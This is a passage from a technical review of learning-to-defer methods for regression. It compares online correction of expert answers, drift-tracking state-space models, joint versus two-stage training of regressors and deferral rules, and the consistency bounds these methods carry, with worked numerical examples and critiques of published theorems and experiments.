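where $P_2(u)=(3u^2-1)/2$ and $P_3(u)=(5u^3-3u)/2$. The constant term removes a bias, and the linear term moves the answer towards or away from the model's. The other two terms let the adjustment depend on the size and sign of the disagreement. The coefficients can also vary with the input, for example if a sensor reads too high only in summer.

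The limit on the coefficients keeps every correction below $R+D$, but it also restricts how much bias the system can remove. With $R=15$ and $D=20$ degrees, the largest constant shift is about 1 degree, a third of what the forecaster above needs. If the same temperatures are measured in units of 5 degrees, the largest shift is 5 degrees, so the choice of unit matters here, as it does for the fee. In their experiments with real temperatures, Montreuil and colleagues use the model's root-mean-square error on early data as the unit.

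The system fits the coefficients by least squares, predicting the expert's error $Y-M$ from the disagreement. It fits one set of coefficients for each expert, using only the answers obtained from that expert, and a shared set using the answers obtained from all experts. If experts tend to err alike, the shared set gives a reasonable starting correction for a new expert. The system keeps each expert's own set so that it can reuse it if the expert leaves and returns.

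For each expert, the system uses a weighted average of the two fits, starting with equal weights. After each purchase, it multiplies each fit's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$ and rescales the weights to sum to one, where $\ell$ is a quarter of the fit's squared error, errors are measured as a fraction of $R+D$, and $\eta$ is at most ½. If $\eta$ is ½ and the two fits' errors are always 0.2 and 0.6 on this scale, the better fit has 51% of the weight after one purchase and 88% after fifty. The average's total squared error exceeds that of the better fit by at most a constant for each expert, so a misleading shared fit adds only a limited amount of error.

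### Allowing for an unfinished correction

The forecaster's first few answers each give a squared error of about 9, because the system has not yet learned to subtract 3. If the system judged the forecaster by these errors, it would stop asking. It would then get no more answers to learn from, so the correction would never improve. This resembles the failure that Slow-Start prevents in joint training, where early errors also cut off the data needed to reduce them.

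Bandit algorithms, which choose among options with unknown costs, allow for random noise by assuming that rarely tried options may be better than they have looked so far. Noise averages out, but a correction that is still being learned always makes the expert look worse. Montreuil and colleagues therefore split the expected loss of a purchased answer into the risk under the best allowed correction and a non-negative gap due to imperfect learning. The system cannot observe any single gap, but the sum of the gaps is bounded because the total squared error of online least squares exceeds that of the best fixed coefficients by an amount that grows only logarithmically.

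This bound enters the decision through the estimate of each expert's corrected risk. The system estimates that risk by a regression on past losses, and gives less weight to a loss if its estimate for that kind of case was very uncertain at the time. The weights limit how far the accumulated gaps can distort the estimate. For expert $j$, the system then computes

$$S_j=\hat L-\hat W_j-\beta_j+b_j,$$

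where $\hat L$ is the estimated risk of its own model, $\hat W_j$ the expert's estimated corrected risk and $\beta_j$ the fee. The bonus $b_j$ covers both the noise and the possible distortion. The system asks the expert with the highest score if that score is positive, and otherwise uses its own model.

Suppose the model's estimated risk is 4, the expert's is 5, the fee is 1 and the bonus is 3. The score is 4 − 5 − 1 + 3 = 1, so the system queries the expert even though the expert's estimated risk is higher. If the correction improves and the expert's estimated risk falls to 1, the system keeps querying the expert with little or no bonus. If the expert's estimated risk stays at 5 while the bonus shrinks to 0.5, the score becomes −1.5 and the system stops.

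The main theorem compares this system with an ideal one that knows all the probabilities and, in every round, chooses the best expert and the best allowed correction before seeing the answer. With high probability, the total excess cost over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt T\log(T+1)$, so the average excess per round goes to zero. Besides the bounds $R$ and $D$, the theorem assumes that a fixed set of coefficients for each expert gives a best allowed correction in every context, and that the model's risk and the experts' corrected risks are linear in known features. The shared fit need not be correct, but if the other assumptions hold only approximately, the guarantee gains terms that grow at least in proportion to $T$, and the average excess may not vanish.

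The constants are also large. One of the experiments below uses weather data from Jena, with 12 experts and 64 coefficients for each. With a least-squares penalty of 1, $\eta=\tfrac12$ and a confidence parameter of 0.05, the bound on the summed gaps after 2,000 rounds is about 16,000. A single gap is at most 4 on the same scale, so the sum cannot exceed 8,000. The bound becomes informative only after about 7,400 rounds. Montreuil and colleagues instead choose the bonus and the weighting on validation data for their experiments.

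### Results on four data streams

Montreuil and colleagues test the method on one synthetic stream and three temperature series, from Melbourne, Jena and Delhi. The Melbourne experts are simulated sensors with errors the researchers designed, and the Jena and Delhi experts are frozen machine-learning models. None of the experts are people. The seven baselines are bandit algorithms that use a purchased answer unchanged. The researchers chose each method's configuration from 256 candidates using validation data. The table gives the mean squared error plus fees on test data. The column "correction, ordinary rule" gives the result for the better of two simpler query rules that use the same correction method.

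| Stream | Model alone | Best baseline | Correction, ordinary rule | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.1095 | 0.0832 | 0.0809 | 0.0809 |
| Melbourne | 5.401 | 4.614 | 4.491 | 4.491 |
| Jena | 4.182 | 4.022 | 3.728 | 3.728 |
| Delhi | 2.722 | 2.637 | 2.625 | 2.592 |

The full method beats the best baseline by margins from 1.7% on Delhi to 7.3% on Jena. On three streams, the ordinary rule for deciding when to ask does equally well to five decimal places, so the gain there comes from correcting answers, not from the new rule. The new rule helps only on Delhi, where it accounts for nearly three quarters of the improvement. The repeated runs vary only the learner's random choices on one fixed stream, so they do not show how much the margins would vary with other data.

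At these fees, the full method asks an expert in every test round on Jena and Delhi, so these results test its choice of expert but not its decision to ask one. A separate study on Jena tries six fees from 0.17 to 8.52. The method asks an expert in 96% of rounds at the lowest fee, 9.7% at 0.85 and 0.1% at the highest. It has the lowest cost at all six fees, but its lead over the best baseline shrinks from 0.31 to 0.008. At the highest fee, that baseline never asks an expert, and correction can add little.

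### Experts whose accuracy drifts

The theorem's fixed coefficients rule out an expert whose bias changes in ways the input features do not reveal. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, address such changes directly. In the version from January 2026, the system chooses one of the available experts in each round, then sees the true value and that expert's forecast. It models expert $k$'s signed error, the forecast minus the true value, as

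$$e_{t,k}=\Phi(x_t)^\top\big(B_k\,g_t+u_{t,k}\big)+\text{noise}.$$

The factor $g_t$ represents conditions that affect all the experts, such as unusually changeable weather, and $B_k$ describes how strongly expert $k$ responds to them. The state $u_{t,k}$ represents the expert's own drift, and $\Phi(x_t)$ makes the error depend on the input. A hidden regime, which can switch abruptly, determines how $g_t$ and $u_{t,k}$ change. The system updates its estimates with a version of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking hidden quantities from noisy observations.

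The shared factor $g_t$ lets the system learn about experts it did not query. Suppose two experts respond equally to $g_t$, which has variance 4, and each also has a drift variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1. Each error has variance 6, and the two errors have covariance 4. If the queried expert's error is 3 degrees higher than predicted, the system raises its prediction of the other expert's error by $\tfrac46\times3=2$ degrees. If the covariance were zero, that prediction would not change.

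The system computes a predicted cost for each expert. Under squared error, this is the square of the predicted error's mean, plus the error's variance and the expert's fee. The system then chooses the expert with the smallest ratio $\delta_k^2/I_k$, where $\delta_k$ is the expert's predicted cost minus the lowest one, and $I_k$ measures how much the expert's error would reveal about the regime and the shared factor. The rule is meant to sometimes choose an expert with a higher predicted cost to gain information. As written, however, it never does, because the expert with the lowest predicted cost has $\delta_k=0$, so its ratio is zero.

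In a synthetic test with regimes that alternate every 150 rounds, the method had an average cost of 13.58, compared with 14.68 without the shared factor, 21.92 for the better of two bandit baselines, and 23.05 for the best single expert. This test closely matches the model's assumptions. On Melbourne temperatures, the method had a cost of 5.69, compared with 5.72 for always using the same expert and 5.88 for the better baseline. Removing the shared factor raised the cost to 5.78, an increase of 1.6%, although the paper's text gives about 16%. Neither test included a fee.

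This method outputs the expert's forecast unchanged. If it predicts that an expert will be 3 degrees too high, it adds 9 (3 squared) to that expert's predicted cost, although it could use the same estimate to correct the forecast by subtracting 3 degrees.

### Choosing what the expert sees

A system can also improve an expert's answer by giving the expert extra information beforehand. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, the system chooses both an expert and a source of information for that expert, such as retrieved documents or further details of a transaction. Each source has its own fee, and the system must choose before seeing the information. For each expert, the best rule finds the source with the lowest expected loss, including the fee, and considers using no source as an option. It then compares the experts on that loss.

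An obvious surrogate, which multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the source of extra information, is not Bayes-consistent. Suppose one expert costs 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while another costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without extra information. With exponential losses, the surrogate gives each expert a value of $2\sqrt{uv}$, where $u$ and $v$ are the expert's two costs. The values are 0.60 and 0.40, so the system wrongly picks the second expert, because the first expert's value includes the 0.90 cost of an option the system would never use.

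The paper's consistent alternative uses one expert without extra information as a reference. It estimates how often the reference errs, and how often each combination of expert and source errs when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If the reference errs 20% of the time, and a combination errs 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% when it is wrong, the combination's overall error rate is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=0.2$. The system adds each combination's fees to its error rate and picks the combination with the lowest total. The consistency proof also covers bounded numerical losses, but the experiments involve only classification, and the gains were small. On a fact-checking task, the average cost was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for a surrogate that treats every combination as a class.

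### With and without a surrogate loss

Of these three methods, only the one that chooses the expert's information minimises a surrogate for its deferral loss. The other two compare estimated costs. To do this, the correction method fits the errors and risks by least squares, while the time-series method estimates a probability model of the errors. Both work online and resemble the risk-estimating approach to two-stage training, and neither uses the two-stage surrogate of Mao and colleagues.

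Online deferral can use a surrogate, at least for classification. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, minimise a convex hinge loss by gradient descent as cases arrive. Their system learns only whether the label or expert it chose was right, so it sometimes chooses at random to learn about the others. In round 1,000, it does so with probability 10%. An $\mathcal H$-consistency bound turns the guarantee for the surrogate into one for the deferral loss. If the surrogate's minimizability gap is zero, the total excess loss over the best fixed rule after $T$ rounds is of order $T^{2/3}$.

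Dang and colleagues improve this to order $\sqrt T$ if one option is almost certainly the best in every round. Over 10,000 rounds, that option would need at least 99% of the total weight the surrogate assigns to the available options. The correction method achieves nearly the same rate without this condition, but it receives the true value in every round and relies on linear models of the risks.

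## Does joint training of the regressor and the deferral rule help?

Li and colleagues object that joint training can get stuck in a bad solution. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of patch. The first has a mean cellularity of 30% and a conditional variance of 25, and the second has a mean of 60% and a variance of 400. The deferral cost is 100 squared percentage points. The best system predicts 30% for the first kind and defers on the second, for an expected loss of (25 + 100)/2 = 62.5.

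Suppose that early in training the regressor answers 50 for the first kind. Its risk there is 25 + 20² = 425, so the deferral rule sends both kinds to the pathologist, and the loss is 100. Changing only the regressor's answer for the first kind then has no effect on the loss, because the rule defers those cases, and changing only the rule increases the loss. Small changes to both don't help either, because the answer has to fall below about 38.7 before the regressor's risk is lower than the loss of 100 from deferring.

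Li and colleagues prove that such traps exist whenever the inputs have a continuous distribution and the conditional variance is below the deferral cost for some inputs and above it for others. In the proof, they shift the regressor away from the conditional mean by $2\sqrt c$ on the low-variance inputs, which is 20 points in the example. The system then defers everything, and moving the regressor by less than $\sqrt c$ still leaves a squared bias of at least $c$ on those inputs. They also prove that a procedure that updates the regressor and the rule in turn can get stuck in the same way.

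The trap affects cases with high bias and low variance. The regressor could learn to predict these well, but the deferral rule cannot distinguish them from noisy cases. Ordinary regression avoids the problem because it keeps penalising the regressor's error until its prediction moves from 50 to 30.

### Whether the surrogates have the same trap

The proof concerns the deferral loss itself, but Li and colleagues also cite it against the nonconvex surrogate of Cheng and colleagues. Whether the objection applies to this surrogate depends on how much weight the binary loss leaves on the squared error of a deferred case. The table gives this weight for the first kind of patch, with the deferral score set to its best value for the regressor's current answer.

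| Binary loss | Weight when the regressor answers 50 | Weight when it answers 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.21 | 1.61 |
| Squared, $(1-zr)^2$ | 0.15 | 2.56 |
| Hinge | 0 | 2 |
| Sigmoid | approaches 0 | approaches 1 |

With the logistic or squared loss, the gradient still moves the regressor from 50 towards 30, and the weight grows as it moves. If the regressor can take any value at each input, the surrogate's derivative is zero only at the conditional mean, so the trap disappears. With the hinge loss, the surrogate at the best score is twice the truncated loss, $2\min(R,c)$, where $R$ is the regressor's risk. It is flat wherever $R$ exceeds the cost $c$, so the trap remains.

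Requiring the binary loss to be always positive, as the theorems of Cheng and colleagues do, therefore doesn't quite separate safe losses from unsafe ones. The sigmoid loss is always positive, but its weight can shrink towards zero. The squared loss is zero at a score of −1 for a deferred case, so it fails the requirement, but the best score never reaches −1 if deferring has a positive cost.

Their experiments give some support to this distinction. The main results use absolute error as the binary loss, which lets the weight of a deferred case fall to zero. In the appendix, they repeat the tests on five tabular datasets with the squared loss. With neural networks, the squared loss gave a lower total loss than absolute error in 19 of 24 settings. On Airfoil at a deferral cost of 20, the total was 9.27 with the squared loss (standard deviation between runs 0.42) and 11.32 with absolute error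 (0.75). Many of the other differences were small.

With the hinge loss, the system did worse on the face photographs than an ordinary regressor that predicted every case. Its total losses were 104.29 and 111.54 at deferral costs of 110 and 120, compared with 100.34 for the regressor. The system deferred 74% and 67% of the photographs, which is what one would expect if it was deferring cases that it could have learned to predict. This happened even though the training used Slow-Start. Poor tuning could also have produced this result, and the experiment does not rule it out.

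### A missing condition in two theorems

Li and colleagues also say that two of Cheng and colleagues' theorems are incorrect. According to one, the best regressor in a class $\mathcal H$, as judged by the surrogate, is the conditional mean. According to the other, the best deferral rule in a class $\mathcal R$ makes the same decisions as the variance rule. Neither theorem assumes that the classes contain these functions.

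As written, the first statement is false for restricted classes. In the earlier example, the conditional mean of the four patches is not a straight line, so no straight line can equal it. The proofs choose the best value separately at each input, which is valid only if the classes are rich enough. Cheng and colleagues mention a class that is "strong enough" only in the proof of a later bound. The criticism is therefore correct, but the Bayes-consistency result still holds because Bayes-consistency concerns all functions.

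Li and colleagues propose requiring the classes to contain the optimal regressor and the optimal deferral rule. This fixes the theorem about the regressor but not the one about the rule. Suppose three equally common kinds of patch have feature values of 0, 1 and 10 and conditional variances of 400, 80 and 80, and that deferring costs 100. The system should defer only the first kind. A linear score can do this, such as one that is positive when the feature exceeds ½. But if the regressor returns the conditional mean, the linear score that minimises the logistic surrogate is about −0.94, −0.81 and 0.32 on the three kinds, so the system wrongly defers the second as well. The theorem about the rule needs a class that contains the best *score* at every input, which with the logistic loss is $\ln(c/\sigma^2(x))$.

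### A less accurate model in a better team

The best-known example in favour of joint training comes from classification. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) studies a person who either accepts a model's recommendation or solves the case alone. In the paper's main setting, a correct decision scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and solving a case alone subtracts 0.5 for effort. The person always solves cases correctly, for a net score of 0.5, so accepting a recommendation is worthwhile only if it has at least a 0.75 probability of being right.

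In their example, a linear classifier has to separate several clusters of points. The most accurate boundary passes so close to one cluster that the model is unsure about it, and the person has to check those points. A different boundary misclassifies another cluster but lets the person accept the model's predictions on the first without checking. On 10,000 synthetic points of this kind, training the linear model to benefit the team lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 69.3% but raised the average payoff from 0.593 to 0.654.

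The neural network results from the same experiments seem to contradict Li and colleagues' reply that a richer class of models removes such conflicts. A network with two hidden layers classified the synthetic points perfectly, but training it for the team lowered its accuracy to 90% and raised the payoff from 0.854 to 0.911.

A perfect classifier would score 1 if the person accepted every answer, but the network scored only 0.854 because its confidence was below 0.75 on about 29% of the points, and the person solved those again. A separate deferral rule that estimated the network's actual risk could have avoided this without changing the classifier. The reply holds for systems with a good deferral rule, but it does not cover systems that rely on the model's own confidence.

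Bansal and colleagues tested team training on four real datasets, covering credit approval, loan risk, repeat offending and deaths in hospital. They trained models to maximize the expected payoff, calculated from the model's confidence. This reduced the payoff actually earned on all four datasets, with both linear models and neural networks.

To rule out poor optimization, they also reduced each dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the linear classifier with the highest actual payoff. On test data, this classifier beat the ordinary one by 0.005 and 0.007 on two of the real datasets and did worse by 0.004 and 0.016 on the other two. Team training should have had the best chance to help here, because a linear model has limited capacity.

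Bansal and colleagues also encountered the problem described above. A randomly initialised model was unsure about nearly every case, so the person would have solved them all, making the payoff constant and the gradient zero. They solved this by starting from the most accurate classifier, much as Slow-Start begins with ordinary regression.

### Linear regressors with neural-network experts

Mao and colleagues give the most direct comparison of joint and two-stage training for regression. They use the Airfoil, Concrete and Housing (Boston house prices) datasets. The regressor and the deferral rule are linear, and the experts are the three neural networks described earlier. The table gives the mean squared error of the whole system without consultation fees, with standard deviations over three random data splits.

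| Dataset | Training | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | Joint | 18.98 ± 2.44 | 13.16 ± 0.93 | 8.53 ± 1.57 |
| Airfoil | Two-stage | 18.64 ± 1.96 | 13.33 ± 0.92 | 8.81 ± 1.56 |
| Housing | Joint | 14.85 ± 5.40 | 14.75 ± 3.53 | 12.43 ± 2.03 |
| Housing | Two-stage | 16.26 ± 5.58 | 14.82 ± 3.60 | 12.02 ± 1.97 |
| Concrete | Joint | 104.38 ± 5.55 | 41.08 ± 2.05 | 37.83 ± 2.60 |
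| Concrete | Two-stage | 114.73 ± 6.50 | 44.46 ± 5.34 | 36.75 ± 1.76 |

Joint training has the lower error in six of these nine comparisons and in eight of nine further comparisons with fees of 4, 8 and 12 for the three experts. The difference exceeds both standard deviations in only three of the 18 comparisons, and joint training has the lower error in all three. Two of them are on Concrete with a single expert, where joint training reduces the error by 8 to 9%.

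The comparisons with fees are harder to interpret because the reported error excludes the fees. A system that consults experts more often can have a lower error but a higher total of error plus fees. On Airfoil with two experts and fees, for example, the error was 13.79 with joint training and 15.12 with two-stage training. If the jointly trained system consulted the second expert on an extra 17% of cases, at a fee of 8 each, the extra fees would cancel its advantage.

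Mao and colleagues attribute the weaker two-stage results mainly to errors accumulating across stages, particularly when the first regressor is poor. The capacity argument offers a more specific explanation, which applies here because the regressor is linear. The number of experts also matters. Joint training does better in five of six comparisons with one expert and all six with two, but only three of six with three. As experts are added, its surrogate gives kept and deferred cases more similar weights. Better experts also leave fewer cases for the regressor to answer.

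### Neural-network regressors

Cheng and colleagues test their surrogate on seven datasets: the face photographs, the BreastPathQ patches, and five tabular datasets, including Airfoil, Housing and Concrete. They report that it significantly outperforms ordinary regression in almost all cases. But ordinary regression has to answer every case, so when the deferral cost is low, even a system that defers every case can beat it. A fairer baseline is either answering every case or deferring every case, whichever has the lower total loss. In the main results, the surrogate's total loss was up to 26% below this baseline on the patches but at most 7% below it on the photographs.

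Comparing against either baseline doesn't show whether joint training helps, because a two-stage system can defer too. The relevant comparison is with the plug-in method of Denis and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues implement it by training one network to predict the value and another to predict the variance. At similar deferral rates, the jointly trained system had lower error on answered cases in 16 of 17 comparisons. These comparisons cover four tabular datasets, but not Airfoil or either image dataset.

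On each of the four datasets, the advantage was smallest at the lowest deferral rate. On Concrete, it was 5.8 when the system deferred 44% of cases (19.29 versus 25.13) and 0.9 when it deferred 13% (30.33 versus 31.23). The capacity argument predicts this pattern, because a regressor that answers nearly every case cannot specialise much. However, a poor variance estimate also does more damage when the system defers more cases, so the advantage could come from a better deferral rule.

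SelectiveNet, the other method in that comparison, is also trained jointly. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, describe a network with three outputs: a prediction, a selection score between 0 and 1, and a second prediction that is used only in training. The system answers if the selection score exceeds 0.5. The training loss is

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{selective}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{auxiliary}}.$$

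The selective loss weights each case's error by its selection score and adds a penalty for deferring too often. The auxiliary loss is the ordinary error of the second prediction on all cases. According to *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (2023), without the auxiliary loss the network concentrates on the cases it will answer before it has learned basic features, and overfits to them. The two losses are usually weighted equally ($\alpha=\tfrac12$), so this joint method already includes some training on every case.

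Li and colleagues use this design to separate the effects of joint training from those of the network's structure. They test on eight tabular datasets of 506 to 5,875 cases, repeating each test ten times. One version of SelectiveNet sets $\alpha=1$, which removes the auxiliary loss. A two-stage version first trains the network by ordinary regression on all cases, then freezes its main body and trains the prediction and selection outputs with the same selective loss. A second two-stage version uses the ordinary regressor and predicts its loss on each case. The table gives mean squared errors, with standard deviations, for a target deferral rate of 30%.

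| Dataset | Two-stage, predicted loss | Two-stage, same outputs | SelectiveNet, $\alpha=1$ | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 6.55 ± 0.82 | 6.12 ± 0.72 | 4.98 ± 1.01 | 4.85 ± 0.79 |
| Concrete | 33.35 ± 5.98 | 35.92 ± 4.01 | 66.04 ± 19.12 | 45.16 ± 17.88 |
| Energy | 1.25 ± 0.23 | 1.42 ± 0.12 | 1.54 ± 0.50 | 1.19 ± 0.45 |
| Forest | 2.22 ± 0.82 | 2.30 ± 1.16 | 2.63 ± 1.40 | 2.44 ± 1.13 |
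| Housing | 6.75 ± 2.46 | 6.03 ± 1.97 | 6.25 ± 3.01 | 6.01 ± 2.55 |
| Parkinsons | 6.94 ± 0.64 | 13.56 ± 1.96 | 11.72 ± 1.83 | 12.13 ± 3.59 |
| Solar | 0.60 ± 0.34 | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 0.39 ± 0.32 | 0.38 ± 0.30 |
| Wine | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.03 |

The two middle columns give the clearest comparison because those systems differ mainly in whether the body of the network was first trained on all cases. Across target deferral rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the two-stage version had the lower error in 13 of 24 comparisons, the joint version had it in 10, and they tied in one. On Concrete, the two-stage version was far better at every rate. On Airfoil, the joint version was better at every rate, and the difference at 20% (5.66 versus 7.51) was larger than both standard deviations.

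The choice of deferral rule can matter more than how the regressor is trained. On Parkinsons, the dataset with the most cases, the two-stage system that predicts its own loss had about half the error of the other two-stage system. Li and colleagues attribute SelectiveNet's success to its architecture and learned features, not to joint training. Their conclusion fits most of these results but doesn't explain those on Airfoil.

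The experiments also cover fixed deferral costs of 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 on the same datasets. The two-stage kernel method had the lowest total loss in all 32 settings. Three other two-stage systems, which also began with ordinary regression, did much worse, so most of the kernel method's advantage comes from its kernel rule rather than from two-stage training. A two-stage system that used the same outputs as SelectiveNet had the lower loss in 13 settings, SelectiveNet had the lower loss in 16, and the two tied in three. The tests did not include the surrogate of Cheng and colleagues.

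The method of Okati and colleagues is the clearest example in these experiments of a system that defers cases it could learn to answer. It deferred every test case in all 32 settings. The method trains the regressor only on cases whose current error is below the deferral cost, with a minimum of 32 cases per batch. Li and colleagues suggest that the regressor overfitted to this small subset. Low deferral costs cannot fully explain the failure. On the wine-quality data, at a deferral cost of 2, Li and colleagues' system answered 99% of cases and had a total loss of 0.23, while this method deferred every case and had a loss of 2.00.

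### Does capacity explain the results?

Capacity alone doesn't seem to explain when joint training helps. If it did, joint training would help linear models and make little difference to flexible ones. On Concrete, joint training beats two-stage training with a linear regressor and one expert, and loses badly with the networks of Li and colleagues. But the jointly trained networks of Cheng and colleagues beat the plug-in method on the same dataset, and joint training also wins with networks on Airfoil.

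Differences between implementations make it risky to compare results across papers. On Concrete, with a target deferral rate of about 30%, Cheng and colleagues reported an error of 25.02 for SelectiveNet, while Li and colleagues reported 45.16. The two groups used networks of different shapes and split the data differently. The gap between their results is larger than most of the differences between joint and two-stage training that the experiments are meant to detect.

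A direct test would vary the size of the regressor while keeping the data and the type of deferral rule fixed. The advantage of joint training should shrink as the regressor grows. Cheng and colleagues train both linear models and networks, but compare only the networks with a two-stage method. The amount of data would also have to vary, because a network that could represent the conditional mean may not learn it from the roughly 720 training cases that Li and colleagues have on Concrete. In that case, giving less weight to some of the cases can hurt the regressor more than specialising helps it.

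The experiments also don't test joint training where it should help most, with an expert who is much better on some cases than on others. Cheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues use a constant deferral cost and no expert, so the regressor should keep the cases with the lowest risk. The experts of Mao and colleagues are networks that see the same features as the regressor. A pathologist might be excellent on one type of tissue and poor on another. A small regressor could then specialise in the second type, even if it is harder, as in Mozannar and Sontag's example of an expert who is perfect on one of two groups. A constant cost cannot favour that kind of specialisation, so these results may understate how much joint training can help with human experts.

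## Which guarantees carry over from classification

Most guarantees for classification have a counterpart in regression. In both settings, averaging the loss over the possible true values gives one expected loss for each option, and the deferral rule chooses from a finite list of options. The main difference is that the regression bounds depend on the size of the errors.

The table covers six guarantees. A surrogate has realizable consistency if, whenever some system in the class has zero deferral loss on the data, minimising the surrogate within the class also gives zero deferral loss.

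| Guarantee | Joint training | Two-stage training | Conditions in regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-consistency | Yes | Yes, if the regressor also converges to the best one | Bounded losses, for the general proofs |
| Excess-loss bound | Yes | Yes | Bounded losses, unless the bound is linear |
| $\mathcal H$-consistency bound | Yes | Yes | As above, with minimizability gaps added |
| Realizable consistency | Yes with one expert | For the deferral rule only | Exact answers and no fees |
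| Learning bound from finite samples | For abstention | For plug-in abstention rules | Bounded targets (joint); gradually changing mean and variance (plug-in) |
| Probability that the expert is right | No | No | Relative expected costs take its place |

### The bound for joint training

Mao and colleagues assume that the regressor's loss never exceeds $\bar l$ and that the cost of deferring to expert $j$ never exceeds $\bar c_j$. Write $B=\bar l+\sum_j\bar c_j$. The class of deferral rules must be able to pick any option at any given input, as linear models and neural networks can. The multiclass loss $\ell$ must be at least the zero-one loss and must have a bound of the form $\Gamma(t)=\beta t^\alpha$ in ordinary classification, with $0<\alpha\le1$. If $t$ is the excess surrogate loss plus the surrogate's minimizability gap, then

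$$\mathcal E_{\text{def}}(h,r)-\mathcal E^*_{\text{def}}+\mathcal M_{\text{def}}\;\le\;\max\Big\{t,\;(n_eB)^{1-\alpha}\,\beta\,t^{\alpha}\Big\}.$$

For the logistic loss, $\Gamma(t)=\sqrt{2t}$, so the right-hand side is the larger of $t$ and $\sqrt{2n_eBt}$.

The square root comes from turning the choice among options into ordinary classification. At one input, let $a_k$ be the expected loss of option $k$ and $T$ the sum over all options. The surrogate's weights $T-a_k$ add up to $n_eT$, and dividing by that sum gives the shares

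$$p_k=\frac{T-a_k}{n_eT},$$

which behave like label probabilities. Suppose the rule picks option $k$ although option $m$ is best, and let $s$ be the surrogate excess at this input. The classification bound gives $p_m-p_k\le\sqrt{2s/(n_eT)}$, and multiplying by $n_eT$ gives

$$a_k-a_m\le\sqrt{2n_eT\,s}.$$

Since $T$ is at most $B$ and the square root is concave, the same inequality holds on average over all inputs.

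The separate term $t$ covers inputs where the system is right to answer but the regressor's answer is poor. The regressor's loss has a weight of at least 1 there, so its excess error is at most the surrogate excess. In practice the square root is the larger term, because it is smaller than $t$ only when $t$ exceeds $2n_eB$, and the bound is then above any loss the system could have.

With three experts and all four bounds equal to 100, $B$ is 400 and the bound is $\sqrt{2400\,t}$. To guarantee an excess deferral loss of at most 1, training must bring $t$ down to 1/2,400. If all four options have expected losses near 100, the surrogate's minimum is about 2,200, so training has to get within about one part in five million of that minimum.

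A tighter proof could not remove most of this requirement. If the best option has an expected loss of 100 and the other three have 101, the rule can pick a wrong option with a surrogate excess of only about 1/840.

### Typical and worst possible errors

Changing the units does not tighten the guarantee relative to the size of the losses. If we multiply every loss and fee by 10, the surrogate excess $t$ and the bound $B$ both grow tenfold, so $\sqrt{2n_eBt}$ does too. The excess deferral loss grows by the same factor.

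The guarantee is weaker when the worst possible error is far above the typical one. Suppose a cellularity model and one pathologist both have a mean squared error of 100, and we want a guaranteed excess of at most 10. A squared error can reach 10,000, so $B$ is 20,000 and $t$ must be at most 0.0025. If neither could be off by more than 20 points, $B$ would be 800 and $t$ could be as large as 0.0625.

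The proof can be improved here because it uses only the expected losses at each input, not the individual errors. With a frozen regressor, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality allows the average of $T$ over all inputs to replace $B$. In the example that average is 200, so a $t$ of 0.25 would be enough, which is a hundred times the original value.

The same observation makes the boundedness assumption less restrictive. Taken literally, the assumption excludes squared error whenever the target has no upper limit, as with insurance claims or a true value with normally distributed noise. The bound from Cheng and colleagues requires only that the regressor's *expected* squared error at each input not exceed some number $M$. Normal noise with bounded variance meets this condition. A linear regressor may still fail it if its inputs are unbounded, because its bias can then grow without limit.

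Clipping predictions to the range of the true values can bound the loss without increasing any error. If every true value lies between 0 and 100%, moving a prediction of 107% to 100% always reduces the error. Capping the loss itself also bounds it, but can change whether the system should defer. Suppose the model is always off by 10 points, while the expert is exact 95% of the time and otherwise off by 50. Their mean squared errors are 100 and 125, so without a deferral fee the system should answer. With squared errors capped at 900, the expert's average falls to 45 and the system defers. The theorem then holds for the capped loss, not the loss the user cares about.

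### The bounds for two-stage training

For a frozen regressor, Mao and colleagues prove the same bound without the separate term $t$. It compares the deferral rule with the best rule for that regressor, however bad the regressor is. A further theorem covers both stages:

$$\mathcal E_{\text{def}}(h,r)-\mathcal E^*_{\text{def}}+\mathcal M_{\text{def}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathcal E_L(h)-\mathcal E_L^*(\mathcal H)+\mathcal M_L(\mathcal H)}_{\text{first stage}}\;+\;(n_eB)^{1-\alpha}\beta\,t_2^{\alpha}.$$

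Here $\mathcal E_L$ is the ordinary regression loss and $t_2$ is the second stage's surrogate excess plus its gap. With the logistic loss and the earlier numbers, a first-stage excess of 0.5 and a $t_2$ of 1/9,600 guarantee a total excess of at most 1 if the gaps are zero. The bound adds the regressor's excess unchanged, but multiplies the rule's excess by 2,400 and then takes the square root. This structure resembles Li and colleagues' split into prediction and calibration error.

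Letting the surrogate excesses go to zero over all functions gives Bayes-consistency for both kinds of training. In two-stage training, the regressor must also approach the best possible one, because a good second stage cannot make up for a regressor that stays far from it on cases the system should keep.

### One expert, and bounds without a square root

Cheng and colleagues proved a bound for joint training with abstention. It assumes that the regressor's conditional risk is at most $M$ and the deferral cost is at most $C$. When the excess surrogate loss is $u$, the excess deferral loss is at most $u$ for the hinge surrogate. For the logistic and squared surrogates, the printed theorem gives the smaller of $2u$ and $2\sqrt{(M+C)u}$ as the bound, but its proof ends with the larger.

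The smaller bound fails on a single input. Let the variance be 110 and the cost 100, and let the regressor return the conditional mean. If the score is just above zero, the system answers when it should defer, for an excess loss of 10. The logistic surrogate's excess is only 0.24. The smaller bound is twice that, or 0.48, which is below the actual excess of 10, while the larger bound, $2\sqrt{210\times0.24}$, is about 14. The factor $\tfrac12$ that Mao and colleagues print for the logistic loss with one expert also fails on this input. Their general result gives $\sqrt2$.

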